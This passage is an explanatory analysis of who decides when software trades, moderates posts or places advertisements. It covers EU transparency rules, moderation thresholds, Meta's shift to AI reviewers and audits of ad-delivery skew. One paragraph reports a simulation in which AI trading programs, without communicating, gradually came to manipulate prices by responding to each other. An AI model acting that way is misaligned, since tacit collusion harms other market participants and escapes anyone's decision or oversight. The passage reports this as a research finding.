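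ESMA's briefing says that professional trading without algorithms "can be considered an exception nowadays", but it gives no percentage for trades by algorithms. Any percentage would depend on what counts as a trade made by an algorithm. In 100 trades by a hypothetical firm, an algorithm might determine at least one parameter in 95, have primary responsibility for execution in 80 and make the investment decision in 30. A headline could give any of these numbers as the share of trades made by algorithms, but only the last indicates how often a program chose what to buy or sell.

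Surveys of British finance seem at first to contradict ESMA. The latest is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 105 firms, including banks and insurers, answered its detailed questions about AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal.

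| How firms use AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| To support people's decisions | 80% |
| To carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| With conditional autonomy, needing a person's approval for certain actions | 22% |
| With broad autonomy, starting and carrying out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

No more than 9 per cent expected to use agents for sensitive activities such as executing trades, even including plans for the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, which are among the largest firms, do not allow AI to decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times.

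The two accounts are compatible because they are about different software. A rule that sells 9 per cent of the past minute's volume is an algorithm under MiFID II, but few people would call it an AI agent. A bank can forbid AI to choose its trades and still let older programs split its orders and set its quotes. The survey is therefore good evidence that British firms are wary of giving agents authority, but not that people decide the details of most trades.

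The survey's categories also share a weakness with the ten-level scale. How much an agent can do "within predefined rules" depends on the rules, even though the label sounds more cautious than "broad autonomy". An agent that ran the sale of 6 May 2010 would belong in the predefined-rules category, since it would have done exactly what its rule required.

The surveys also don't show whether agents are gaining authority. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms said that 55 per cent of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making and that 2 per cent were fully autonomous. The 2 per cent in 2026 is a share of firms, not uses, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether anything changed. The 2026 measure would also stay the same if a firm with one broadly autonomous agent acquired fifty more.

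Counting autonomous programs one at a time can also miss what they do together. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School simulation in which AI programs traded with one another. Even without communicating, they could gradually come to manipulate prices by responding to each other's trades. In real markets, transaction reports could identify the program behind each trade, but no single program, and possibly no person, would have decided to manipulate prices, because the manipulation would come from how the programs reacted to each other.

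Firms often don't know much about the programs they use, either. In the 2026 survey, 24 per cent of respondents reported deep knowledge of AI systems from outside suppliers, compared with 77 per cent for systems they had built themselves (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Some 81 per cent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts instead. These figures cover all kinds of AI in British finance, not just trading. But an EU investment firm that knew as little about a trading algorithm it had bought would still be solely responsible for the algorithm's compliance, and its staff would find it hard to judge when to use their power to switch it off.

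## Who decides what is removed in automated content moderation?

Content moderation enforces the law and a platform's own rules on what its users post. The EU requires social media platforms, as it does investment firms, to record how far software was involved in their decisions. Platforms report only the posts they restrict, just as firms report only the trades they make. The platforms' reports therefore omit most of what moderation software does, since it leaves far more posts alone than it removes.

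### One post from rule to appeal

Suppose a cook posts a recipe below a photo of a carving knife. The photo's caption, "You're next", is addressed to a turkey just outside the frame. The platform forbids threats, and its classifier, a program that estimates the probability that a post breaks a rule, gives the post a score of 0.85. The platform automatically removes anything above 0.8, so the post disappears within seconds. With a score of 0.7, it would have gone to a human reviewer, who might have noticed the recipe.

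| Step | What happens | Function | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Staff define what counts as a threat | None | Policy staff, within the law |
| Scan | Software reads the caption and the photo | Information acquisition | Engineers |
| Score | The classifier estimates the probability of a violation | Information analysis | The engineers who build and train it |
| Threshold | Software compares the score with 0.8 | Decision selection | Whoever set the threshold |
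| Automatic removal | Software takes the post down | Action implementation | Engineers |
| Review queue | Software picks doubtful posts and puts them in order | Information acquisition | Whoever sets the queue's range and order |
| Review | A person keeps or removes the post | Decision selection | The reviewer, within the policy |
| Appeal | The platform reconsiders | Decision selection | Complaints staff, or software they supervise |

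The four-function model has no place for the written policy, because defining a threat isn't a step in handling any particular post. Applying the threshold counts as highly automated decision selection, but comparing 0.85 with 0.8 leaves nothing to decide. Whoever chose 0.8 had settled the outcome before the cook's post existed.

On the ten-level scale, the automatic removal is at level 7 if the person is the cook, because the platform has to tell her about it. If the person is a platform employee, the removal is probably at level 8, because employees find out only if they look it up. Sheridan and Verplank had one operator in mind, so they didn't need to say which person the scale refers to.

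### Deriving the threshold

A platform can make two kinds of mistake. It can remove an innocent post, at a cost a, or leave up a post that breaks the rules, at a cost b. If p is the probability that a post breaks the rules, removal is the cheaper choice, by the same reasoning as for turning an aircraft, when

p × b > (1 − p) × a

which rearranges to

p > a / (a + b)

If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed violation, a is 4, b is 1 and the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8.

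People disagree more about these costs than about those of needless turns and missed conflicts. Someone who receives threats every day would set b much higher than a comedian would. The platform may also count only its own costs, such as fines and lost advertising, and the cook's lost audience costs it almost nothing.

If the scores are accurate, about one in five posts scoring just above 0.8 is innocent, and the platform accepts those mistakes to catch the other four. If *a* were 9, the threshold would be 0.9, and the cook's post would stay up, along with many real threats. Whoever sets *a* is making policy, but no one can infer that policy from a single removal. The cook learns that her post broke the rule on threats, but she doesn't learn how many jokes like hers the platform was willing to remove to catch real threats.

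The formula assumes that the platform can only remove a post or leave it up. Suppose it can also have a person check the post at a cost c, which covers wages and the strain of looking at horrible things all day, and suppose that reviewers are always right. A review is then worthwhile if c is less than both the expected cost of removing the post, (1 − p) × a, and that of leaving it up, p × b, so p has to lie between

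c / b and 1 − c / a

With a and b still at 4 and 1 and a review cost c of 0.4, reviewers see posts scoring between 0.4 and 0.9, including the cook's. If c rises to 0.7, the range shrinks to between 0.7 and 0.825, and software removes her post. At 0.8 the range disappears and nobody reviews anything. A finance department can therefore shift decisions to software by making reviews more expensive, without changing the rules or the classifier.

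### A million posts

Suppose the platform receives 1,000,000 posts in a day.

| Route | Posts | Removed | Who settles each post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic removal | 10,000 | 10,000 | Software |
| Human review | 5,000 | 4,000 | A reviewer |
| Left up unseen | 985,000 | 0 | Software |

Software made 10,000 of the 14,000 removals (about 71 per cent), but it decided the outcome for 995,000 of the million posts (99.5 per cent) without a person looking at them.

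The 71 per cent figure excludes every post that software left up, which matters to anyone those posts threaten. The 99.5 per cent figure exaggerates the software's power, because most of the 985,000 are things like holiday photos, which no reviewer would have removed either. A fairer measure would count only posts that reasonable people might disagree about, but the platform would need people to find them.

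Platforms' own accuracy figures give some idea of how many violations stay up. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the figures that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU published for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported that its automated moderation had a precision of 0.96, meaning that 96 per cent of the posts it identified as violations were violations, and a recall of 0.52, meaning that it caught 52 per cent of all violations.

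If the software in the example did as well, 9,600 of its 10,000 removals would be correct, and about 18,500 of the million posts would break the rules. Even if all 4,000 of the reviewers' removals were also correct, about 4,900 violations would stay up. Someone who checked only the automatic removals would find 400 mistakes and think the system very accurate.

YouTube reported that its moderation software had a recall of 0.9996 for advertisements and 0.0015 for users' posts. A recall of 0.0015 would mean that the software caught 15 of every 10,000 violations, so YouTube probably measured something other than recall.

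### What platforms have to record

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a platform to give the people affected a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes, blocks or demotes a post because the post is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. The statement must cover any use of automated means, under Article 17(3)(c). Article 24(5) requires platforms to submit their statements to a public database run by the European Commission.

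The database separates finding a post from deciding what to do about it. The European Commission's *API and Schema*, which includes changes from July 2025, lists "Yes" and "No" as the values for the field `automated_detection`, and "fully automated", "partially automated" and "not automated" as the values for `automated_decision`. A platform can therefore report that software found a post and a person decided to remove it, which it could not do with a single level of automation.

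In the million-post example, the platform would file 10,000 statements marked "fully automated". The reviewers' 4,000 removals could be marked "not automated", because a person decided to remove each post, or "partially automated", because software selected which posts the person saw. The platform would file no statements for the 986,000 posts that stayed up, including the 1,000 that reviewers looked at and kept.

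None of the database's fields records the classifier's score, the threshold or how errors were weighed in setting it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) assesses the format against ten questions and finds that a reader could not re-derive a decision from it. The paper doesn't consider this a defect, because the database is meant to provide transparency at scale and has to exclude personal data. That is fair, but if a platform lowered its threshold from 0.8 to 0.7, outsiders could only guess that this was why removals rose.

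Under Article 20, the cook can complain to the platform, and so can someone who reported a post that the platform then left up. Article 20(6) forbids platforms to decide complaints solely by automated means and requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise the decisions. This guarantees some human involvement, but only for people who complain. If 2 per cent of the 10,000 automatically removed posts led to complaints, staff would be involved in 200 cases.

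Supervising can also be much weaker than deciding, for instance if staff only check a sample of the software's rulings every Friday.

### How platforms fill in the fields

In early September 2026, the database's home page showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous six months. The European Commission put the share of fully automated decisions at 43 per cent, but this is not a figure for social media. Google Shopping files the large majority of all statements, according to Maynard, who analyses the database on a personal website, and nearly all of its statements are about product listings that don't belong on the service.

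Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci collected all 630 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the second half of 2025 and compared them with the platforms' transparency reports.

| Platform | Statements | Automation according to the statements | The platform's own report |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 169 million | 91% fully automated | A similar share of automated decisions |
| Pinterest | 169 million | 99% found by people and decided partly by software | Very high levels of full automation |
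| Facebook and Instagram | 237 million | None fully automated | Extensive automated moderation |
| X | 0.2 million | Almost none automated | About 21 million removals and other actions on its own initiative, none of which appear in the database |

The differences between platforms are too large to take at face value. When Trujillo and colleagues counted partly and fully automated decisions together, Facebook's statements came close to its own report. This suggests that Facebook files as "partially automated" much of what it elsewhere calls fully automated. TikTok and Facebook may have read the form differently, so their "fully automated" figures, nine decisions in ten for TikTok and none for Facebook, are not a reliable comparison of how much authority each gives to software.

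Pinterest's entries are puzzling because one would expect software to find content and people to decide what to do about it. One possible explanation is that a reviewer judges an image once and software then removes every copy. The software would then be applying one person's decision thousands of times, much as a trading algorithm splits up a fund manager's order. On the form, this would look the same as thousands of cases in which software and a reviewer each contributed to the decision.

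X's statements cover only illegal content that someone reported, which is about 1 per cent of its moderation. Even these are hard to believe, because X reports that people handled practically every such post on the day it appeared, without any automation. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) examined 353 million statements from the database's first 100 days and found more inconsistencies in X's data than in any other platform's.

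These problems have persisted. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024, a period that included the European Parliament elections. X still marked 99 per cent of its recent decisions as manual and reported no delay, although most concerned synthetic media such as deepfakes, which are hard to spot by hand in large numbers. On one day in May, TikTok reported in more than 12,000 statements that it had moderated posts before they were published. These errors made up only about 0.1 per cent of its statements that day, but a simple automatic check would have caught them.

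Tessa and colleagues also looked for signs that platforms had changed their moderation for the elections, as several said they had in their risk assessments. They found no major shift, except for a surge in LinkedIn's actions against comments containing election misinformation in September. Humans made almost all of those decisions, about 45 days after the comments were posted. The platforms may have done little, or they may have taken measures that don't produce statements. For example, a platform that lowered its threshold for removing false claims about voting would have made an important decision, but the database would show only a few more removals.

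In *Trading nuance for scale*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) studied 439 million statements in the database from September 2023 to January 2024 and found that platforms applied 99 per cent of their decisions uniformly across the EU or the wider European Economic Area. Whoever sets a threshold at one of these companies therefore usually sets it for the whole region, even though countries define much illegal content differently.

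Automated detection was associated with faster enforcement. When TikTok restricted posts specifically in France, it often relied on people to find them, and its median delay was more than 30 days. This doesn't prove that reviewers cause the delay, because platforms may send them the cases that would take longest anyway. Papaevangelou and Votta couldn't check whether language made a difference, because none of the eight platforms reported the language of the posts.

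### Replacing the reviewers

Until recently, platforms that automated moderation mostly let a classifier handle the clear cases and left the doubtful ones to people. Large language models can now handle the doubtful ones too. In March 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would use more advanced AI systems over the next few years to "transform our approach to content enforcement" (Meta, 2026).

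By June the change was well under way, but reports differ on its size. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) relays a Financial Times report in which people familiar with the matter said that language models had taken over about 50 per cent of Meta's requests for human review that year. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), citing Axios, attributes the 50 per cent to Meta itself and describes it as AI's share of all content review. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) reports a goal of more than 90 per cent by the end of the year, but only for specific formats.

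The percentage depends heavily on what it is a share of. If a language model took over half of the 5,000 reviews in the million-post example, the share of posts settled without a person would rise only from 99.5 to 99.75 per cent. If it took over 90 per cent of them, the share would be 99.95 per cent. That is a rise of less than half a percentage point, but the 4,500 posts that people would no longer review are the ones the classifier found hardest to judge.

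Replacing a human reviewer with a model transfers decisions as well as work. The reviewer had to apply a policy that others wrote, but she could use her judgment in cases its writers hadn't foreseen. That discretion now belongs partly to the model and partly to the staff who instruct it, who can change how it handles every post at once.

Some of Meta's employees think the change has gone badly. In November they told the Guardian that "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, were moderating the company's platforms (Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). They also said that the AI systems often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta rejected this account, saying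 that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 per cent more violations, and that users could still appeal.

Both sides could be right. Suppose a batch of posts contains 330 violations. Reviewers find 280, miss 50 and remove 50 innocent posts, making 100 mistakes in total. The AI finds 308, misses 22 and removes 65 innocent posts, making 87 mistakes. The AI therefore finds 10 per cent more violations than the reviewers and makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes.

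| | Wrongful removals | Missed violations | Total mistakes | Cost if a = 4 and b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 50 | 50 | 100 | 250 |
| AI | 65 | 22 | 87 | 282 |

The AI makes fewer mistakes, so it does better if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, but it does worse if a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed violation. Meta didn't specify which mistakes it counted. If it counted only wrongful removals, the AI would do better in both cases. An outsider can't tell whether the change was an improvement without knowing which mistakes Meta counted and having some idea of how bad each kind is. Meta's tests also don't address the employees' complaint about how hard it is to reach a person who can correct a mistake.

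Appeals usually still go to human reviewers, according to 凤凰网科技. As models take over first reviews, appeals become the main stage at which a person outside the policy and engineering teams decides what happens to a particular post.

### When a post is never removed

A platform can also make a post hard to find without removing it. Suppose a feed gives each post the score

v × (1 − p)

where v is how much a reader is likely to want the post and p is again the probability that it breaks the rules. The feed shows her the twenty posts with the highest scores. A post with v at 0.8 and p at 0.5 scores 0.4. If the twentieth post in one reader's feed scores 0.3, she sees it. If the twentieth post in her brother's feed scores 0.5, he doesn't, even if he would have liked it just as much.

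This system has no removal threshold, and whether anyone sees the post depends partly on what other people wrote that day. But a person still chose the formula that sets the post's score. If an engineer squared the term 1 − p, the score would fall to 0.2 and neither reader would see the post.

The four-function model classifies a feed sorted by software in two ways. For the reader, the feed is highly automated information acquisition, because software sorts the information and she decides what to read. The electronic strips that put aircraft in order for a controller work similarly. For the author, the feed is highly automated decision selection, because software decides who sees her post. Both classifications are correct, and a designer who considered only the reader's would miss the platform's power over the author.

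The ten-level scale rates a single decision, and it isn't clear which decision that would be here. It could be the order of one person's feed at one moment, or the total audience of one post across millions of feeds. Software decides the order of each feed, but no person or single run of the program decides the total audience.

European law has begun to treat ranking as potentially involving decisions. Draft guidelines from the board of Europe's data protection authorities (EDPB, 2025) do not rule out that showing someone particular content through a recommender system could be a "decision" under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the article at issue in the SCHUFA case. This would apply especially where the consequences for the person were serious, so it would probably not cover most feeds.

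The DSA goes further for authors by requiring a statement of reasons for demotion, and the database has an option for it. This works well when a platform identifies a post as a violation and demotes it. If the feed ranks a post low because few people are likely to want it, the author may lose just as many readers but gets no statement. The formula above combines the two reasons. Even a post with p at 0.01 loses a little of its score because it might break the rules, and a platform that sent a statement for every such loss would have to send one to nearly every author. In practice, the platform would have to choose how large a reduction counts as a demotion, which would determine who gets a statement.

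## Who decides which advertisement a person sees?

Software chooses both the posts and the advertisements in a social media feed. Advertisers pay for their places, so the platform holds an auction whenever there is room for an ad. An advertiser may take part in millions of these auctions without watching any of them.

### One auction on Facebook

Suppose a woman opens Facebook on her phone, and there is room for an ad below the first few posts. According to PPC Land, a trade publication about online advertising, Meta's retrieval software first cuts tens of millions of ads down to thousands that might suit her, in the time it takes a page to load. Learned models then predict how likely she is to click on each remaining ad or buy something because of it. Bidding software works out how much each advertiser should offer, and an auction picks the winner.

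The highest bid doesn't always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula by which Meta ranks the ads:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the models' estimate of how likely she is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Suppose a car maker bids £2 a click and a boot shop bids £1, and their ads have the same quality score. If the models estimate a 1 per cent chance that she will click on the car ad and a 3 per cent chance that she will click on the boot ad, bid times action rate is 2p for the car and 3p for the boots, so she sees the boot ad. If they had estimated a 2 per cent chance for the car ad, its figure would have been 4p and she would have seen that ad instead.

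Meta's machine learning controls all three quantities in the formula, as Imana and colleagues point out. That includes the bid, because advertisers generally specify a budget and leave Meta to bid for them.

| | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Advertiser | What to advertise, the objective, the budget, any target return, and limits such as the country |
| Platform | Which ads to accept, the auction's rules, and which settings advertisers can change |
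| Learned models | Which ads reach the auction, how likely this person is to click or buy, and how good each ad is |

Bidding software combines the advertiser's settings with the models' predictions. Rival advertisers also affect which advertisement a person sees, because their bids determine what each place in the feed costs.

### Deriving an automated bid

Advertisers used to submit detailed bids, such as one for each group of search keywords. With automated bidding, they state a goal and some limits, and software works out a bid for every auction. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Google researchers, sets out the mathematics.

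Suppose an advertiser sets a budget B and a target return τ, which is the value she wants for each pound she spends. Meta offers a setting of this kind, a minimum return on ad spend. Advertisers call each showing of an ad an impression. Let v be the predicted value of an impression, such as the sales it is likely to bring, and let p be its price. The system chooses which impressions to buy so as to make their total value as large as possible, within two limits:

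total p ≤ B

total v ≥ τ × total p

To weigh the limits against the value, give each of them a price. The price of the budget limit, μ, is how much more value the system could get if it had one more pound to spend. The price of the return limit, λ, is how much more value it could get if it were allowed to miss the return target by one pound of value. An impression brings v. It also moves the campaign v − τp further inside the return limit, or outside it if the number is negative, and it uses up p of the budget. It is therefore worth buying when

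v + λ(v − τp) − μp ≥ 0

which rearranges to

p ≤ v(1 + λ) / (μ + λτ)

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The advertiser's own bid therefore affects whether she wins but not what she pays. If the system bids exactly

v(1 + λ) / (μ + λτ)

it wins the impressions that are worth their price and loses the rest.

Aggarwal and colleagues derive the same bid in different notation. Their formula is v(1 + αt) / (α + β), where α and β are the multipliers on the two limits and t = 1/τ is the most the advertiser will spend per pound of value. Setting λ = αt and μ = β gives the formula above.

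For example, a boot shop has £100 to spend on advertising in a day and wants £5.50 of sales for every £1 spent. For simplicity, suppose its ad could reach four groups of 1,000 people, with a single price for reaching each group.

| Group | Predicted sales per impression | Price | Sales per £1 of ads | Shop's bid | Impressions bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past customers | 20p | 2p | £10 | 6.7p | 1,000 |
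| Hikers | 15p | 3p | £5 | 5p | 1,000 |
| Dog walkers | 12p | 4p | £3 | 4p | 750 |
| Students | 10p | 5p | £2 | 3.3p | 0 |

The system can buy all the past customers and hikers, but only 750 dog walkers before the average return falls to 5.5. At that point it has spent £80 for predicted sales of £440. It hasn't reached the budget, so μ is 0. Its bid for dog walkers must equal their price, so 12(1 + λ) / (5.5λ) = 4. This gives λ = 1.2, which makes every bid a third of the predicted sales.

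The target applies only to the average. Ads shown to dog walkers bring in £3 for each £1 spent, well below what the shop asked for, but the system buys them because ads shown to past customers bring in so much more. The owner might have refused to advertise to dog walkers if someone had asked her about them separately.

If she lowers the target to 4, the budget becomes the tighter limit. λ is then 0, μ is 2 and every bid is half the predicted sales. The system spends the whole £100, and its ads reach all the dog walkers and 200 students, 450 more people than before the change.

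The choice of objective matters as much as the limits. Suppose the shop keeps 25p of every £1 of sales before paying for ads. Under the original target, advertising to the 750 dog walkers costs £30 and brings in £90 of sales, of which the shop keeps £22.50. These ads reduce the shop's profit from £37.50 to £30, but the system buys them because its objective is sales. Aggarwal and colleagues describe another objective, value minus cost, which would have ruled out these ads. They add that advertisers must then put a monetary value on what they want, which can be hard.

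The platform earns £80 instead of £50. *Online Bidding Algorithms for Return-on-Spend Constrained Advertisers* (2022) describes an arrangement in which the platform supplies the bidding software, so the company that places the shop's bids also runs the auction. This gives the platform a reason to prefer objectives that use up the budget, even if its software follows the shop's instructions perfectly.

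The formula simplifies real auctions. In 2019 Google's ad exchange switched to first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid, and in these the best bid is no longer a fixed multiple of v. The values of λ and μ also can't be known at the start of the day, so the software estimates them from past data and corrects them as the day goes on. If the ads have cost more than planned so far, it bids less for the next person. Whether a woman sees the boots ad at six o'clock can therefore depend on how much the shop spent showing it to other people at noon.

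The software also does not know v when it bids. *Auto-bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) explains that the true value may emerge only some time after the auction, so a model has to predict it. If the model had put students at 10p when they would really have spent 30p, the shop would have missed its best customers. It could hardly have spotted the mistake from its sales figures, because no ads would have gone to students.

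### Coding one impression or a whole campaign

The decision to show a single ad belongs near the top of the ten-level scale. Software decides whether to bid for the woman on her phone and how much to offer, and then shows her the ad. The shop's owner can't approve or veto the choice. She also can't find out about it by asking, because Meta doesn't report individual bids and costs to advertisers, and this puts the decision above level 8. Level 10 of the 1978 scale fits best because the software can also decide not to bid.

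The campaign as a whole belongs near the bottom of the scale, at level 1 in the 1978 wording, because the owner decided to advertise boots, chose the budget and the target, and then handed the job to a computer. In the four-function model, all four functions are highly automated for the impression, while for the campaign automation is low for the decision and high for the action.

The fund manager's purchase and its slices had the same pair of codings. But it made no difference to her which 3,000 shares the algorithm bought in a given minute, because one share in the food company is as good as another. People are not interchangeable in this way, because even if a hospital doesn't care which qualified nurses see its ad for a nursing job, a nurse who doesn't see it may miss the job.

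Between these two decisions is the makeup of the audience, which looks like a decision but may not be one. Suppose the hospital asks for an audience of men and women, and 8,000 of its 10,000 impressions go to women. The hospital chose to advertise and software chose each viewer, but neither chose the figure of 80 per cent. Coding the campaign or any single impression would miss that figure, so a regulator concerned about discrimination would have to look at the audience as a whole.

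### Identical targeting, different audiences

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested how far delivery alone can shape an ad's audience. They spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads. In their main comparisons, they ran ads at the same time with the same target audience, budget and bidding strategy, so that only the content differed.

The job ads covered eleven kinds of work, with five different pictures for each. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white for lumber jobs, 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 per cent Black for taxi driver jobs. Among ads for homes, the Black share of the audience ranged from about 51 per cent to over 72 per cent.

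Facebook didn't report viewers' race, so the researchers had to infer it from location. They uploaded lists of voters from North Carolina, where public records include race. One list had only white voters from some parts of the state and only Black voters from others. Facebook reported where people saw each ad, which indicated their probable race. For the housing ads, the researchers repeated the test with the areas swapped, in case people in the two areas wanted different kinds of home.

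The skew could have come from users' clicks or from Facebook's own predictions. To find out which, Ali and colleagues made pictures about 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. When they targeted all American adults, the invisible pictures with stereotypically male subjects reached an audience about 58 per cent male, compared with 44 per cent for those with female subjects. People couldn't see any difference between them, which is strong evidence that Facebook was classifying the images automatically.

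An ad's budget also affected who saw it. When the researchers ran identical ads with different daily budgets, men made up over 55 per cent of the audience at the lowest budgets and under 45 per cent at the highest, probably because women cost more to reach and an ad with a small budget loses more of the auctions for them.

Advertisers choose the picture and the budget, so they influence who sees their ads. But an employer that cuts its budget probably doesn't know that this also makes its audience more male. The trader who chose to sell at 9 per cent of volume was in a similar position. The experiments covered one platform and the researchers' own ads, so they don't establish how skewed job ads were in general. Advertisers also want some kinds of skew, and few people would object if an ad for country music reached mostly country fans.

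The first changes restricted the advertisers. In 2019, to settle lawsuits, Facebook stopped letting them target housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code. That could not fix the problem in the experiments, where the targeting was already neutral. A 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice dealt with delivery itself. It required Meta to compare the audience that each housing ad reached with the audience that was eligible to see it. If half the eligible audience is male but only 40 per cent of an ad's impressions go to men, the variance is

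½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1

or 10 per cent. Meta's Variance Reduction System raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to reduce this number, without telling the advertiser.

Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads, with the system applied to one ad in each pair. In all 18 pairs used to measure race, they estimated a variance above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it. However, ads under the system reached 9.82 per cent fewer people on average, and each person cost 12.02 per cent more to reach. Advertisers therefore paid for an audience makeup that the government and Meta had agreed on.

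The measure also counts impressions rather than people, so an ad would score as perfectly balanced if a hundred men each saw it once and one woman saw it a hundred times.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it seems to have less effect. Without the system, 60 to 65 per cent of the audience for a test ad for a hair product was Black. The share fell to 43 or 44 per cent when the researchers labelled the ad as housing, but only to between 55 and 60 per cent when they labelled it as employment or credit. These figures come from a single ad, although the researchers repeated the test on three audiences. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has also found that Meta discriminated by sex in showing job ads, according to a Dutch lawyer interviewed in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026).

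An audit of Google Search offers better evidence about the advertiser's power. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with an American state agency that was advertising help for people starting businesses and wanted to reach men and women equally. The agency ran two campaigns whose settings differed only in the objective. One was set to maximise clicks on the ad, and the other to maximise further clicks on useful links on the agency's website. Of the impressions for which Google had inferred the viewer's gender, men received 55 per cent in the first campaign and 48.6 per cent in the second. Corpus and Koenecke couldn't establish the cause, but men clicked on the first campaign's ads more often, so showing them to more men would have been one way to increase clicks.

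They then split the budget of the first campaign equally between ads aimed at men and ads aimed at women. Men's share of the spending fell from 56.3 to 49.9 per cent, but their share of impressions fell only to 52.2 per cent, because women cost more to reach. The agency had regained control of where its money went, but only some control of who saw its ads. It also paid more per impression, and these ads missed everyone whose gender Google hadn't inferred. When the researchers included those people, the ads cost less, but men's share was 54.7 per cent, close to its original level.

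### What Meta and Google leave to the advertiser

Meta and Google now sell campaigns in which software makes most of the choices that advertisers used to make. Meta's are called Advantage+ and Google's are called Performance Max.

| Choice | Advantage+ | Performance Max |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | The system can treat the advertiser's age and gender settings as suggestions | The system finds the audience, but the advertiser can exclude some age groups, search terms and customers |
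| Placement | Automatic by default | The system chooses among Google's channels |
| Budget | The advertiser sets the total and the system divides it | The advertiser sets the total and the system divides it |
| The ad itself | Software can create or change text, pictures and video | Software can take pictures from the advertiser's website and make new versions |

Meta's *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads* counts a campaign as Advantage+ only if its audience, budget and placements are all automated. In a changelog, Meta (2025) describes such a campaign as having reached "an optimal level of automation". This is in effect a two-level automation scale, and a campaign drops to the lower level if the advertiser excludes a single placement. Meta warns in the same changelog that if an advertiser sets age and gender as suggestions, it will show ads to people outside them when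 that is likely to improve performance.

Meta has also weakened or removed other controls. PPC Land reports that in January 2025 Meta removed the option to exclude people by detailed interests, saying that ads performed 22 per cent better without it. That October, Meta began allowing up to 5 per cent of a budget to go to each placement an advertiser had excluded. PPC Land calls this a default, while Mobile Marketing Reads' *Meta tightens ad API rules, expands AI-driven targeting with new placement flexibility* presents it as a new feature that adds flexibility.

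In August 2026, some advertisers reported that their placement controls were disappearing. The replacement was a rule that could lower the bid for a placement by at most 90 per cent, so advertisers could bid less for a placement but could no longer block it. A shop that would bid 10p elsewhere would still bid at least 1p for a space it disliked, and might win it if nobody else wanted it.

Google, by contrast, has given advertisers some more control. In January 2025, it began letting all Performance Max advertisers set negative keywords, which are search terms that should not trigger their ads (Akabas, 2025, *Kick off 2025 with new Performance Max features*). It later raised the limit from 100 to 10,000 terms (Google's *More goals and image controls coming to Performance Max*). Search Engine Land's *Google Ads Performance Max gets new controls, reporting, creative insights* also describes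 new age exclusions. In 2026, Google began letting advertisers exclude lists of their own customers, for example to spend the whole budget on finding new ones (Google's *New Performance Max steering and reporting updates coming in 2026*).

Many of Google's other additions are reports. A toy shop can learn from a placement report that its ads ran on a gambling site, but it needs an exclusion to prevent this from happening again. Google also still adds new kinds of placement on its own. Google's *Access new inventory and channel performance reporting in Performance Max campaigns* (2025) announced that ads from American advertisers seeking shop visits could now appear on maps in the navigation app Waze, with "no additional setup". These sources are announcements of new features, so they are a better record of the controls Google has restored than of any it has removed.

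Automation now extends to making the ads. In June 2026, Hale reported in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* that advertisers would need to provide only context and guidance. By October, Meta had AI agents that could build a campaign through conversation, find an audience from a plain-language description and turn still pictures into video, according to Meio & Mensagem's *Meta lança ferramentas e agentes de IA para anunciantes* (2026).

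Advertisers have bought these products on a large scale. According to PPC Land, Meta's automated campaigns were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of over $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from about $20 billion at the end of 2024. Advertisers may well be getting more sales in return for giving up control, but they often rely on Meta to count them. PPC Land cites one test in which Advantage+ caused only 17 per cent of the purchases and other actions that Meta attributed to it. If the same were true of the boot shop, its actual return for each £1 would be about 94p, not the reported £5.50. One test can't show how common such overcounting is, but if the platform's count is that far off, an advertiser who sets a target return has less authority than she thinks.

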